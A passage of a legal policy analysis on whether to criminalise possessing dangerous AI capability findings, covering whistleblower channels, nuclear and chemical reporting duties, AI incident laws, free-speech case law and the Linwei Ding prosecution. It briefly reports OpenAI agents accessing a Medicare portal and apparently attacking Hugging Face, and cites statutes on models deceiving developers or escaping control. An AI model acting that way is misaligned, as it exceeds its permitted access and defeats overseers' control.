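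This channel lets people submit a complaint with its evidence while keeping both inside secure systems, but the agency being criticised controls much of the process. The United Kingdom has a similar difficulty. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that a former security service officer had no public interest defence for giving documents to a newspaper. The judges thought he should have used official channels and, if officials refused him permission to disclose, asked a court to review the refusal.

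Most testers at a private developer could not use the American route, because they do not work for an intelligence agency. If officials classified the developer's results, a tester might lose the ordinary channels without gaining access to the secret one. A statute for dangerous capability findings would need a recipient who has secure storage, understands AI and can take reports from people without security clearances.

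### Does legal fear suppress reports?

Advocates of coordinated disclosure argued in 2024 that the law was discouraging people from reporting dangerous abilities. They wanted a system like the one for software flaws. Whoever found a dangerous ability would tell a central government office, which would pass the report to those who could defend against it, such as health agencies or operators of power grids. This would give them time to act before the public heard about it.

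According to the argument that fear discourages reporting, testing itself could break laws on nuclear secrets or banned substances. Companies worried that officials would leak their trade secrets or use a report against them. Staff and contracted evaluators had signed confidentiality agreements and had no specific whistleblower protection, and people outside the companies often did not know which office to contact.

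This is plausible, but it rests mainly on interviews and legal reasoning, and reports that people decided not to make are hard to count. There is some public evidence of reluctance. Sayidali and colleagues cite a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also describe Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI later backed down. These people feared losing money or their jobs more than going to prison, and a possession rule would add to their fear of prison.

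California and the European Union have since begun protecting some AI whistleblowers, and California has an office that receives reports of serious incidents. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which ended the federal requirement for developers to report certain safety test results. The worry about nuclear secrets remains. Outside evaluators still have no safe harbour, and the central federal office that the advocates wanted does not exist.

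### Turning possession into a duty to report

The law could require those who hold dangerous capability findings to report them, instead of making possession an offence. American nuclear and chemical safety law has worked this way since the 1970s.

The nuclear defect rule, 10 CFR Part 21, applies to companies that build, run or supply nuclear facilities. A company that discovers a deviation in a safety-related part has 60 days to determine whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard, or to send an interim report explaining why it needs longer. Staff must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days of finishing the evaluation. The officer must then notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within two days and send written notice within 30 days, unless the officer knows that the Commission has already been adequately informed.

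Only a director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify is personally liable for the civil penalty, which can now exceed $300,000 per violation. The rule therefore puts the heaviest burden on people with the power to act, and a junior engineer can meet her obligation by telling her superiors. In March 2011, the Commission's inspector general reported that the Commission had imposed no civil penalty or other significant sanction on an operating reactor for a Part 21 reporting failure in at least eight years. Some operators had also misunderstood the rule because official guidance was inconsistent.

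Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical in commerce to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if that person "obtains information" that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA normally accepts notice within 30 days but expects it sooner in emergencies. Penalties can reach nearly $50,000 a day, and a knowing and wilful violation is a crime.

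EPA guidance extends this duty to employees who can appreciate what the information means. They can satisfy it by reporting internally if the company has a suitable procedure. The company must then tell the employee in writing whether it passed the report to the EPA and, if it did not, that she has the right to report to the EPA herself. This simple rule protects against managers who quietly drop a report, and a law on AI findings could copy it almost unchanged.

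The duty to report chemical risks has produced a lot of information, though often late. In 1991 the EPA offered companies reduced penalties if they searched their files for results they should have reported, and they sent in more than 10,000. In 2005 DuPont paid a $10.25 million penalty and promised $6.25 million for environmental projects to settle claims that included withholding evidence about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. DuPont had known since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, but the EPA learned this in 2001, from a lawyer who was suing the company and had obtained its documents. A duty to report therefore works better alongside protection for people who can reveal that a company has ignored it.

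If the law also makes possession an offence, a report made under the reporting duty could amount to a confession. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered firearm because registering it would have meant admitting that he held it illegally. Congress then barred prosecutors from using registration details against the person who supplied them, and the Court upheld the revised law in 1971. An AI statute that punishes unauthorised holding of findings and also compels reports would need a similar bar.

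### Reporting duties for AI

AI law also imposes reporting duties, but usually in response to an event rather than a test result. The Singaporean news outlet CNA explained in September 2026 that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty under American law to disclose it, unless it also involves something like a data breach or harm to investors.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Status |
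|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | In force |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
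| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies offering very costly, high-revenue systems | Incident outside structured testing | 15 days | House bill |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | "Imminent enumerated risk" | 72 hours after completing the assessment | Private draft |

Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or other actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but this does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. Officials also receive some findings in documents that developers write themselves. Large developers in California must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and developers that follow the EU code give the AI Office a safety report on each new model.

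Anthropic's draft is closer to the nuclear and chemical rules because a conclusion about risk triggers the duty to report. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October 2026, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment if they found an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

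Even with the 72-hour deadline, an evaluator who finds a working attack in the first week of a three-month assessment might not have to report it until the end. A better trigger would be the moment the evaluator has reasonable grounds to believe the risk exists. The word "imminent" could also exclude a model that nobody plans to release soon, even though someone might steal it before then. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft would also require developers to report major safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and override some state laws on incident reporting. The draft's value therefore depends partly on which state duties it would remove.

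Congress has competing proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require companies that train frontier models to report safety incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### When the clock starts

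OpenAI's delay in reporting that one of its agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, is a useful test of these rules. SB 53 would probably not have required a report unless someone was hurt or the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The duty on evaluators in Anthropic's draft would not have applied without a risk of mass harm. Australian privacy law requires the organisation that holds people's data to notify them of a breach, and gives it 30 days to assess a suspected one. A government agency cannot begin that assessment until it has reason to suspect a breach, and the developer may be the only party that knows of any reason.

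A rule modelled on section 8(e) would require the developer to report once a responsible employee understood what the agent had done. This seems right, because the portal's operator needs the warning whether or not the incident was catastrophic. The developer could send a short notice first and the technical details later.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much it matters when a reporting deadline starts running. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI went public the next day, which would meet every deadline in the table if the deadlines ran from discovery. But that was ten days after the attack began, and the agents' logs were on OpenAI's servers throughout.

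The law could start the reporting deadline when the developer knew of the incident or, with reasonable monitoring, should have known. Starting it when the logs exist would be unfair to staff who had not read them, while starting it only on discovery would reward a company for not looking. The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and applies to systems offered to others, whereas the attack began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

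### A reporting clause

The clause below could accompany the model clause. It draws on the chemical and nuclear rules but sets shorter deadlines, because someone can copy an exploit in seconds.

1. A person who learns through work for a developer or evaluator that a model gives substantial help with a harm covered by the draft definition must tell the company's safety officer within 24 hours, unless they know that the regulator already has the information.
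2. The safety officer must notify the regulator within 72 hours of hearing from that person and send them the regulator's receipt.
3. A person who has no receipt after seven days, or who reasonably fears that someone will destroy the evidence, may report directly. They are an authorised holder of the records needed for the report until the regulator has received them.
4. Prosecutors may not use a report as evidence that the person who made it held a record unlawfully.
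5. A safety officer or manager who knowingly blocks a report is liable to a civil penalty. An employee who misses the first deadline is not, unless they meant to conceal the danger.

The third item matters most for a whistleblower. It makes her an authorised holder, so she does not commit the possession offence and needs no defence. It might also preserve her protection under the European Directive and the American bill, since the copying would be lawful.

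The clause would produce some false alarms. Testers often see frightening results that disappear when they repeat the test, and a regulator with a small staff could receive more of these reports than it can review. The draft definition requires substantial help beyond public sources, which should keep out the weakest reports, but the regulator would still need people who can tell a real exploit from a faulty test. The regulator would also hold a collection of dangerous findings that spies would want, so first notices should describe the result but leave out the method and the attack code.

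### The tester who thinks managers are hiding the result

In the invented case, 30 people know the elicitation method. One of them has just finished a round of tests in which the model broke into 14 of 20 well-defended networks. She then reads a draft of the public safety report, which describes "limited success against hardened targets". Her manager tells her that the tests used an unusual setup and that the team will repeat them after launch. He may be right about the setup, but she thinks he is protecting the release date.

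Suppose first that the country has a possession offence with the model clause's defences and no reporting clause. On Tuesday she copies the 20 logs, which carry a marking, to a drive at home. She needs the logs for her work but doesn't need a copy at home, so a prosecutor could argue that she is no longer an authorised holder. Her answer is that she kept them to report them, which is convincing only if she contacts the authorities soon.

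If the employee works in California, SB 53 should protect a report to the Attorney General, since her job is to assess catastrophic risk. A materially misleading public statement about that risk would also break the law, but the developer has not published the draft yet. The developer could still dismiss her for copying the files and argue that the dismissal was unrelated to her report. A court applying the *Niswander* factors would consider whether she could have preserved the evidence in another way.

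She might have been able to write down each log's file name, date and hash, and ask the Attorney General to order the developer to preserve those files. The Attorney General could then have used the hashes to check whether the developer handed over altered logs. This would have worked only if the authorities acted before anyone deleted the originals, because a hash cannot restore a missing file.

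Under the reporting clause, she tells the safety officer on Tuesday and copies nothing. The officer has until Friday to notify the regulator and can include the manager's explanation of the setup, so the regulator hears both accounts and can ask for another test. If she has no receipt by the following Tuesday, she may send the 20 logs herself. The 400 people who read the internal summary would also have to report, unless they knew that she or the company had already done so. Notifying all of them that the regulator has the result would remove that duty.

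The clause helps her less if the safety officer answers to the manager who wants to launch. He could delay for a week while someone edits the logs, so she may report directly if she reasonably fears that. The clause does not authorise her to send the logs to a newspaper. In the European Union, she might be able to go public if the authorities failed to act within three months, but a journalist who received working exploits would have to decide what was safe to print.

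## Free speech limits in the United States and Europe

A journalist who received the tester's logs could rely on the model clause's defence for journalism. If a legislature left out that defence, judges might still protect the journalist. The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech or of the press, and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects receiving and passing on information. How far these provisions allow a possession rule depends largely on whether the holder agreed to keep the finding secret, as staff did, obtained it by theft or hacking, or merely received it.

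### Banning information people keep at home

The leading American case on private possession, *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), is about pornography. Police searching Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of film, and a jury convicted him of possessing obscene matter. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction, although it had long held that the First Amendment does not protect the sale of obscenity.

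In Stanley v. Georgia, the state argued that obscene films might lead to antisocial conduct and that banning possession made the ban on distribution easier to enforce. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The case for a rule against possessing dangerous capability findings is uncomfortably similar, because it also relies on the possibility that the findings will be misused and the benefit of recovering them early.

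*Stanley* has limits, however. In a footnote, the justices gave no opinion on bans on possessing other kinds of recorded material. They cited the Espionage Act's provision on keeping defence documents as an example, and said there might be compelling reasons to override a person's right to possess such material. Two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, Justice White wrote that *Stanley* protected possession at home but not distribution, even to willing adults.

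In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could ban possession of child pornography because the state was trying to protect children, not to control what people thought. It reasoned that the market had gone underground, so punishing buyers was a reasonable way to shrink it, and that each picture was a lasting record of the abuse. The Court still ordered a new trial for Clyde Osborne because the jury had not been properly instructed on what the offence required.

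Much of the reasoning in *Osborne* rests on the abuse of real children, so it does not carry over to an exploit written by a model. In 2002 the Court struck down a ban on realistic child pornography made without real children, partly because a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify banning speech. A working exploit or weapon protocol is a means of committing a crime, not just encouragement, so a court would probably treat it more like the defence documents in the *Stanley* footnote than like Stanley's films. An internal memo stating that a model is dangerous has a much stronger claim to protection.

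### Staff who agreed to secrecy

Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968 and signed a promise not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published a book about its work in South Vietnam without that approval. The government sued him but conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information.

In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Frank Snepp, a former CIA agent, had broken a duty of trust by publishing a book without submitting it to the agency for review, regardless of what the book contained. The Court reasoned that a former agent who relies on his own judgement may reveal something that the agency could have recognised as harmful. It imposed a constructive trust, so his profits from the book belonged to the government. He had already received about $60,000. He also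 had to submit future writing for review.

The U.S. Supreme Court added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions even if Snepp had not signed an agreement. But under the procedure it approved, the agency would have to ask a court to stop publication if it could not agree with an author on cuts. Three justices dissented, partly because no statute authorised taking Snepp's profits and the Court had decided a new question without a full hearing.

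*United States v. Morison* (1988), unlike *Snepp*, involved a criminal charge for keeping documents. A naval intelligence analyst had sent secret satellite photographs to a magazine and kept parts of secret reports at home. A federal appeal court upheld his convictions for both and rejected his free speech defence.

Unlike Snepp and Morison, staff at a developer work for a company, which can enforce its confidentiality agreements. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a man sue two newspapers that had promised not to name him and then did. A criminal statute raises a different issue, because the state would be punishing private employees for holding privately created information. The government could argue that the employees took the job knowing the rules and got the material only through it. That argument seems strong for a marked exploit, but it would be much weaker for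 a rule that made engineers submit everything they ever wrote about AI.

### Outsiders who took the file

The Supreme Court observed in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the First Amendment does not make reporters or their sources immune from prosecution for stealing documents or tapping telephones, even if the result is newsworthy. A hacker who copies the elicitation method from a developer's server can therefore expect little protection from the First Amendment. An offence of knowingly keeping the stolen copy would resemble the ordinary offence of keeping stolen goods.

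It is hard to decide who counts as having taken the information. A reporter who asks a tester for logs has not broken into anything, but a prosecutor might call the request a conspiracy to obtain them. The case against Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, could have produced a ruling on this. American prosecutors accused him of helping a source try to crack a password and of receiving and publishing secret documents. He pleaded guilty in June 2024 to a single conspiracy charge, so no appeals court considered how far the First Amendment protected him.

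### Outsiders who merely received it

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) arose from a pay dispute between teachers and a school board in Pennsylvania. Somebody secretly recorded a mobile phone call between two union officials, one of whom talked about blowing off board members' front porches. A man who opposed the union found the tape in his letterbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who played it on air. Federal law prohibited anyone from disclosing the call if they had reason to know that the recording was illegal, and the officials sued.

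The Supreme Court ruled six to three for Vopper. He had played no part in the recording, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the subject was of public concern. The state could not justify punishing him to deter whoever made the recording, since it could usually punish that person directly.

A journalist who receives logs showing that a developer has misled the public would have a similar argument, but *Bartnicki* leaves room for a narrow limit on what may be published. The majority expressly did not decide whether the law could punish disclosure of trade secrets. Two of the six justices in the majority stressed that the speakers had threatened violence and so had little claim to privacy. Publishing a threat may also help protect its targets, but publishing an exploit for an unpatched flaw exposes the affected systems to attack. A court could well hold that a newspaper may report that a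 model broke into 14 of 20 networks but may not print the attack code.

Lower courts have also asked whether the recipient had a duty to keep the information confidential. In *Boehner v. McDermott* (2007), a congressman on the House ethics committee gave newspapers an illegally recorded call. The appeal court held that the committee's confidentiality rules removed the free speech protection he might otherwise have had. An outside evaluator who received a second developer's finding by mistake might be in the same position if her contract required her to keep such findings confidential.

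In the most relevant attempt to prosecute recipients under the Espionage Act, prosecutors charged two lobbyists who had received defence information, mostly by word of mouth, and passed it on. In 2006 a federal judge let the case proceed but required proof of bad faith, and the government dropped it in 2009. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the state may punish an ordinary citizen for keeping defence information that a stranger sent her.

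### Stopping publication in advance

American judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are official orders or licence requirements that stop speech before publication. In June 1971 the *New York Times* began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that a former government analyst, Daniel Ellsberg, had copied. The government sought court orders to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the material. Within three weeks the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that the government had not justified a prior restraint.

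The justices in New York Times Co. v. United States, the Pentagon Papers case, gave different reasons, so the case has no single test. The best-known test comes from Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, who would not stop publication because he could not say that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. White added that he would have no difficulty upholding criminal convictions on facts too weak to justify blocking publication. The newspapers' victory therefore did not establish that keeping the documents was lawful.

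Eight years later, the government found a case it could win. Howard Morland was a freelance writer who, by his own description, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. He had no access to secret documents, but he used interviews and published material to work out three ideas behind the hydrogen bomb: its separate stages, the compression of the fuel, and the use of radiation to carry energy from one stage to the next. *The Progressive* planned to print his article to show that official secrecy did not make anyone safer.

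The magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy on 27 February 1979 and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that much of it was Restricted Data, nuclear information that is secret from the moment it is created, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred them from publishing, and the two sides began collecting statements from scientists.

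In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the defence argued that any diligent reader could find the ideas in the article. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, told the court he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew them. The judge accepted that some of the facts were public but found that nobody had published a correct description of the American design. He thought assembling scattered facts took skill and could itself create a danger.

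Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb, which only five countries then had. He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked a simple point about chain reactions, and nobody noticed for about a year. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

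He distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and whose release, as far as the government had shown, would cause little more than embarrassment. The government could also rely on a specific statute that bans communicating Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone would misuse it. In the end he weighed the serious but correctable damage that a wrongful ban would do to press freedom against the risk of a nuclear war, which could not be reversed. On 26 March, after offering the parties mediation, he issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial.

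Zhang and Henderson point out that he inferred the defendants' "reason to believe" mainly from how harmful the data could be. A developer that has publicly warned that its models may soon help people build weapons, as Anthropic did in October 2024, could hardly deny having reason to foresee the harm.

The defendants asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that others had published the same three ideas, but he refused in a second opinion (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979). In September, while an appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a long letter by another amateur researcher describing how the bomb worked. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

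The case gives some support to an order against publishing a complete protocol for a biological weapon, because the harm would be similar in scale and equally irreversible. The Federation of American Scientists had told Warren to expect such conflicts over genetic engineering. But Warren's ruling was preliminary, binds no other court, and relied heavily on a statute that covers only nuclear information. The case gives almost no support to a possession rule, because the order barred the defendants from disclosing the data but did not make Morland surrender his notes or punish him for working out the secret.

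### Mark and Scher on classifying AI research

Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (September 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply these cases to AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, and the paper is sympathetic to controls. One policy it examines would let an agency classify AI research done outside government and punish anyone who published it.

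Mark and Scher expect courts to treat such a scheme as a "classic prior restraint", their term for a direct government ban on publishing private speech. Academic research is protected speech, and commercial research probably is too, perhaps to a lesser degree. Labelling a paper classified would become a restraint only when the government enforced the label, since the Pentagon Papers were already classified when the *Times* got them.

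They say that the government would have to prove, with hard evidence, that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. They attribute this test to the whole Supreme Court, although, as Warren noted, only two justices adopted it in 1971. They observe that the destructive power of nuclear weapons was beyond doubt in *The Progressive*, while nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They found no clear precedent for stopping publication because of a speculative danger, even an existential one.

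Mark and Scher think licensing the release of models would be easier to defend. Courts accept some licensing of speech if the law sets clear standards, officials decide quickly, judges can review the decision, and the government has to justify a refusal. A licensing rule that singles out particular content must normally pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Here Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either of the two groups in the case was about to attack.

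The argument that Congress must act comes from administrative law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance. The Court's 2024 decision to end deference to agencies also supports the argument. No existing agency has clear power to classify AI research. The Defense Production Act, which the revoked 2023 executive order on AI partly relied on, mainly concerns securing supplies for national defence. A possession offence would need a statute in any case, because neither a president nor an agency can create a federal crime alone.

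Mark and Scher conclude that classification is possible but should avoid blanket bans and cover only direct, immediate and irreparable threats. They also want Congress to exempt the agency from public consultation and White House review, because a single new information request can take more than 200 days to approve. The exemption would let the agency issue rules faster, but it would also remove outside checks from a scheme that judges would already distrust.

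The main objection to their analysis is that a law punishing people afterwards is not a prior restraint. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Alexander v. United States* (1993), which Mark and Scher cite for their definition, when it upheld the seizure of a pornography dealer's business after his conviction. Justice White also drew it in the Pentagon Papers case (1971). If the objection is right, Congress could make it an offence to keep or publish a hazardous output without meeting the very demanding test from that case.

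The best argument for treating classification as a prior restraint is that it works like a licence. A private researcher whose work has been classified needs permission to publish it and can go to prison for publishing without it, even if the article would have been harmless. Even if a court did not call this a prior restraint, that might not help the government much. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish newspapers for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public significance unless the punishment was needed to further a state interest of the highest order.

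The objection seems correct for a possession offence with a fixed definition, such as the draft's rule for working attack code. The reply is stronger for elicitation methods, which the draft controls when an official confirms a marking. The draft would be safer if an outsider could challenge that confirmation in court within days and the government had to justify it.

The facts behind the argument have also changed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the government could now cite a real attack in court. But that attack fell far short of mass death, and a judge would still ask what damage the particular method at issue was likely to do.

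### When the finding is computer code

An exploit is both text that people can read and a tool that computers can run. The same was true of Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote in the early 1990s as a graduate student in California. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed a licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.

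A Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one in 1999. It emphasised that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, but did not hold that all software is speech. The panel left open whether object code, the version a machine runs, is protected, although Mark and Scher say it denied that protection. The full court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing, so the appeal never produced a binding precedent.

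Later courts have often protected code as expression while allowing the state to regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, an appeal court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Under this approach, a rule against possessing working exploits has a fair chance of being upheld if it targets what they do. Mark and Scher argue that training algorithms are probably protected because engineers discuss them, while a model's weights probably are not, because they instruct a machine. An elicitation method written as an English prompt is hard to classify because it is plainly language but also makes the model produce the attack.

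### Article 10 in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows limits for listed reasons, including national security, preventing crime and protecting information received in confidence. The Convention has no separate near-ban on prior restraint. A restriction must have a foreseeable basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society", which the European Court of Human Rights takes to mean that it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate. National authorities have some latitude in judging necessity.

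*Gîrleanu v. Romania* (2018) is unusually close to a possession case. A Romanian journalist obtained secret military documents that had leaked from a unit in Afghanistan. He contacted the armed forces about them and shared them with a few people. Police arrested him, and prosecutors eventually fined him 800 lei, about €240, for gathering and sharing secret information.

The European Court found a violation of Article 10, although the journalist's fine was small. Article 10 covered what he had done before publishing anything, because collecting information is a necessary step in journalism. The documents were out of date and unlikely to cause serious harm, and he had not stolen them. The Romanian authorities had not properly weighed his interests as a journalist against the need for secrecy.

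The European Court of Human Rights accepted Britain's section 58, the offence of possessing information useful to terrorists, in part because it lets people with a reasonable excuse keep such material. Together with *Gîrleanu*, this decision suggests that a European possession rule needs a real defence for journalists and researchers, and that courts must be able to consider how dangerous a particular file still is. It would be difficult to justify controlling an exploit for a flaw that most users have patched.

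### What would probably survive

No court has ruled on a possession rule for dangerous capability findings, so these are predictions from cases about other things.

| Holder | Rule that would probably survive | Rule that would probably fail | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who agreed to secrecy | An offence of knowingly keeping marked material after notice, with a lawful way to report | A lifelong duty to get approval for anything they write about AI | Fairly high, but lower in the United States for staff with no government contract |
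| Outsiders who took the file | An offence of knowingly keeping it, without any grace period | One that treats asking a source for documents as theft | High |
| Outsiders who merely received it | An offence limited to usable attack code or protocols, with notice, defences for journalism and research, and quick access to a judge | Any offence of simply having a finding, especially one that covers headline results | Moderate for the narrow rule in the United States and somewhat higher in Europe; high that the broad one would fail |

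Someone who works out a finding alone, as Morland did, belongs to none of these groups. An independent researcher who gets a working exploit out of a publicly available model has not broken a promise or taken anything. A state could probably require her to secure a mass-casualty weapon protocol or hand it over, but an American court might well refuse to let the state punish her for keeping an ordinary software exploit.

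## Applying the rule to staff at developers

Courts would probably uphold a possession rule most readily against staff who have promised to keep findings secret. Confidentiality agreements, file access limits and trade secret law already restrict these staff, so a new offence is worth creating only if it covers something those restrictions do not.

### Contracts and access limits

An engineer who joins a developer normally signs a confidentiality agreement. If she breaks it, the company can dismiss her, sue her or ask a court to order the return of its files. Such agreements usually cover far more than the draft definition, including headline results and unmarked notes. But they bind only the people who sign them, and the company decides whether to enforce them. It may ignore a breach to avoid discussing a dangerous result in open court.

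Developers also restrict what staff can access. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including a requirement for two people to approve access to a model's weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The company did not claim that these controls would stop a sophisticated insider. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff had to check that a colleague belonged to a secret project before discussing it in a shared office.

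These measures mainly protect weights and new algorithms, which a rival could use to copy the product, and do less to protect findings. A limit on data transfers may catch someone copying the weights, because they fill a very large file, but it would not catch someone copying a page of attack code.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and AI companies. They doubt that developers' voluntary commitments are enough, because competition discourages spending on security and practice varies between companies. One of their more modest suggestions is to give developers wider access to the government's personnel vetting programmes.

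Vetting and file permissions have limits. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that OpenAI dismissed him after the arrest. The accusation is unproven, but file permissions could not stop someone from recording managers as they discuss findings before deciding on a release.

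### Possessing a stolen trade secret

Trade secret law already includes a possession offence. Section 1832(a)(3) of the US criminal code applies to anyone who receives, buys or possesses a trade secret knowing that someone stole it or took it without authorisation. The maximum sentence is ten years.

Prosecutors must also prove that the holder intends to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and that she intends or knows that this will injure the owner. An engineer who keeps a stolen elicitation method could be guilty before she uses it if she is keeping it to start a rival company, but she is not guilty if she is keeping it out of curiosity.

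A related offence, economic espionage, replaces the commercial purpose with a political one. The holder must intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or a body connected to one, and the maximum sentence rises to 15 years. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, under both sections. His case is the best available evidence of how these offences apply to an AI company's staff.

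### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Ding moved from China to the United States in 2010 to study for a master's degree. He joined Google in 2019 and became a lawful permanent resident in 2021. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The first indictment alleged that he pasted text into a notes application on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs. A copy made this way has a different hash from the original and may lose its markings.

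He took information about the hardware and software behind Google's AI models, not the models themselves. EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*, which reproduces a Justice Department announcement, lists the design of Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. Counts of the material vary. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files at trial, the 2025 indictment alleged over 1,000, and the jury saw evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

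Around June 2022, while he was copying the files, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. By December he was joining its investor meetings, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated that November, which described Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors alleged that an intern scanned Ding's identity card at Google's offices while he was in China, so that he would seem to be at work. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

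A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors increased the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the jurors reached their verdict in three hours.

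On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned half of that verdict. He acquitted Ding of economic espionage, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported, but let the theft convictions stand. He held that no rational jury could be sure that Ding had known or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him as saying the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

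On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, two years of supervised release, restitution of more than $189,000 and a fine. The defence had asked for three months' home confinement. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding has appealed. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

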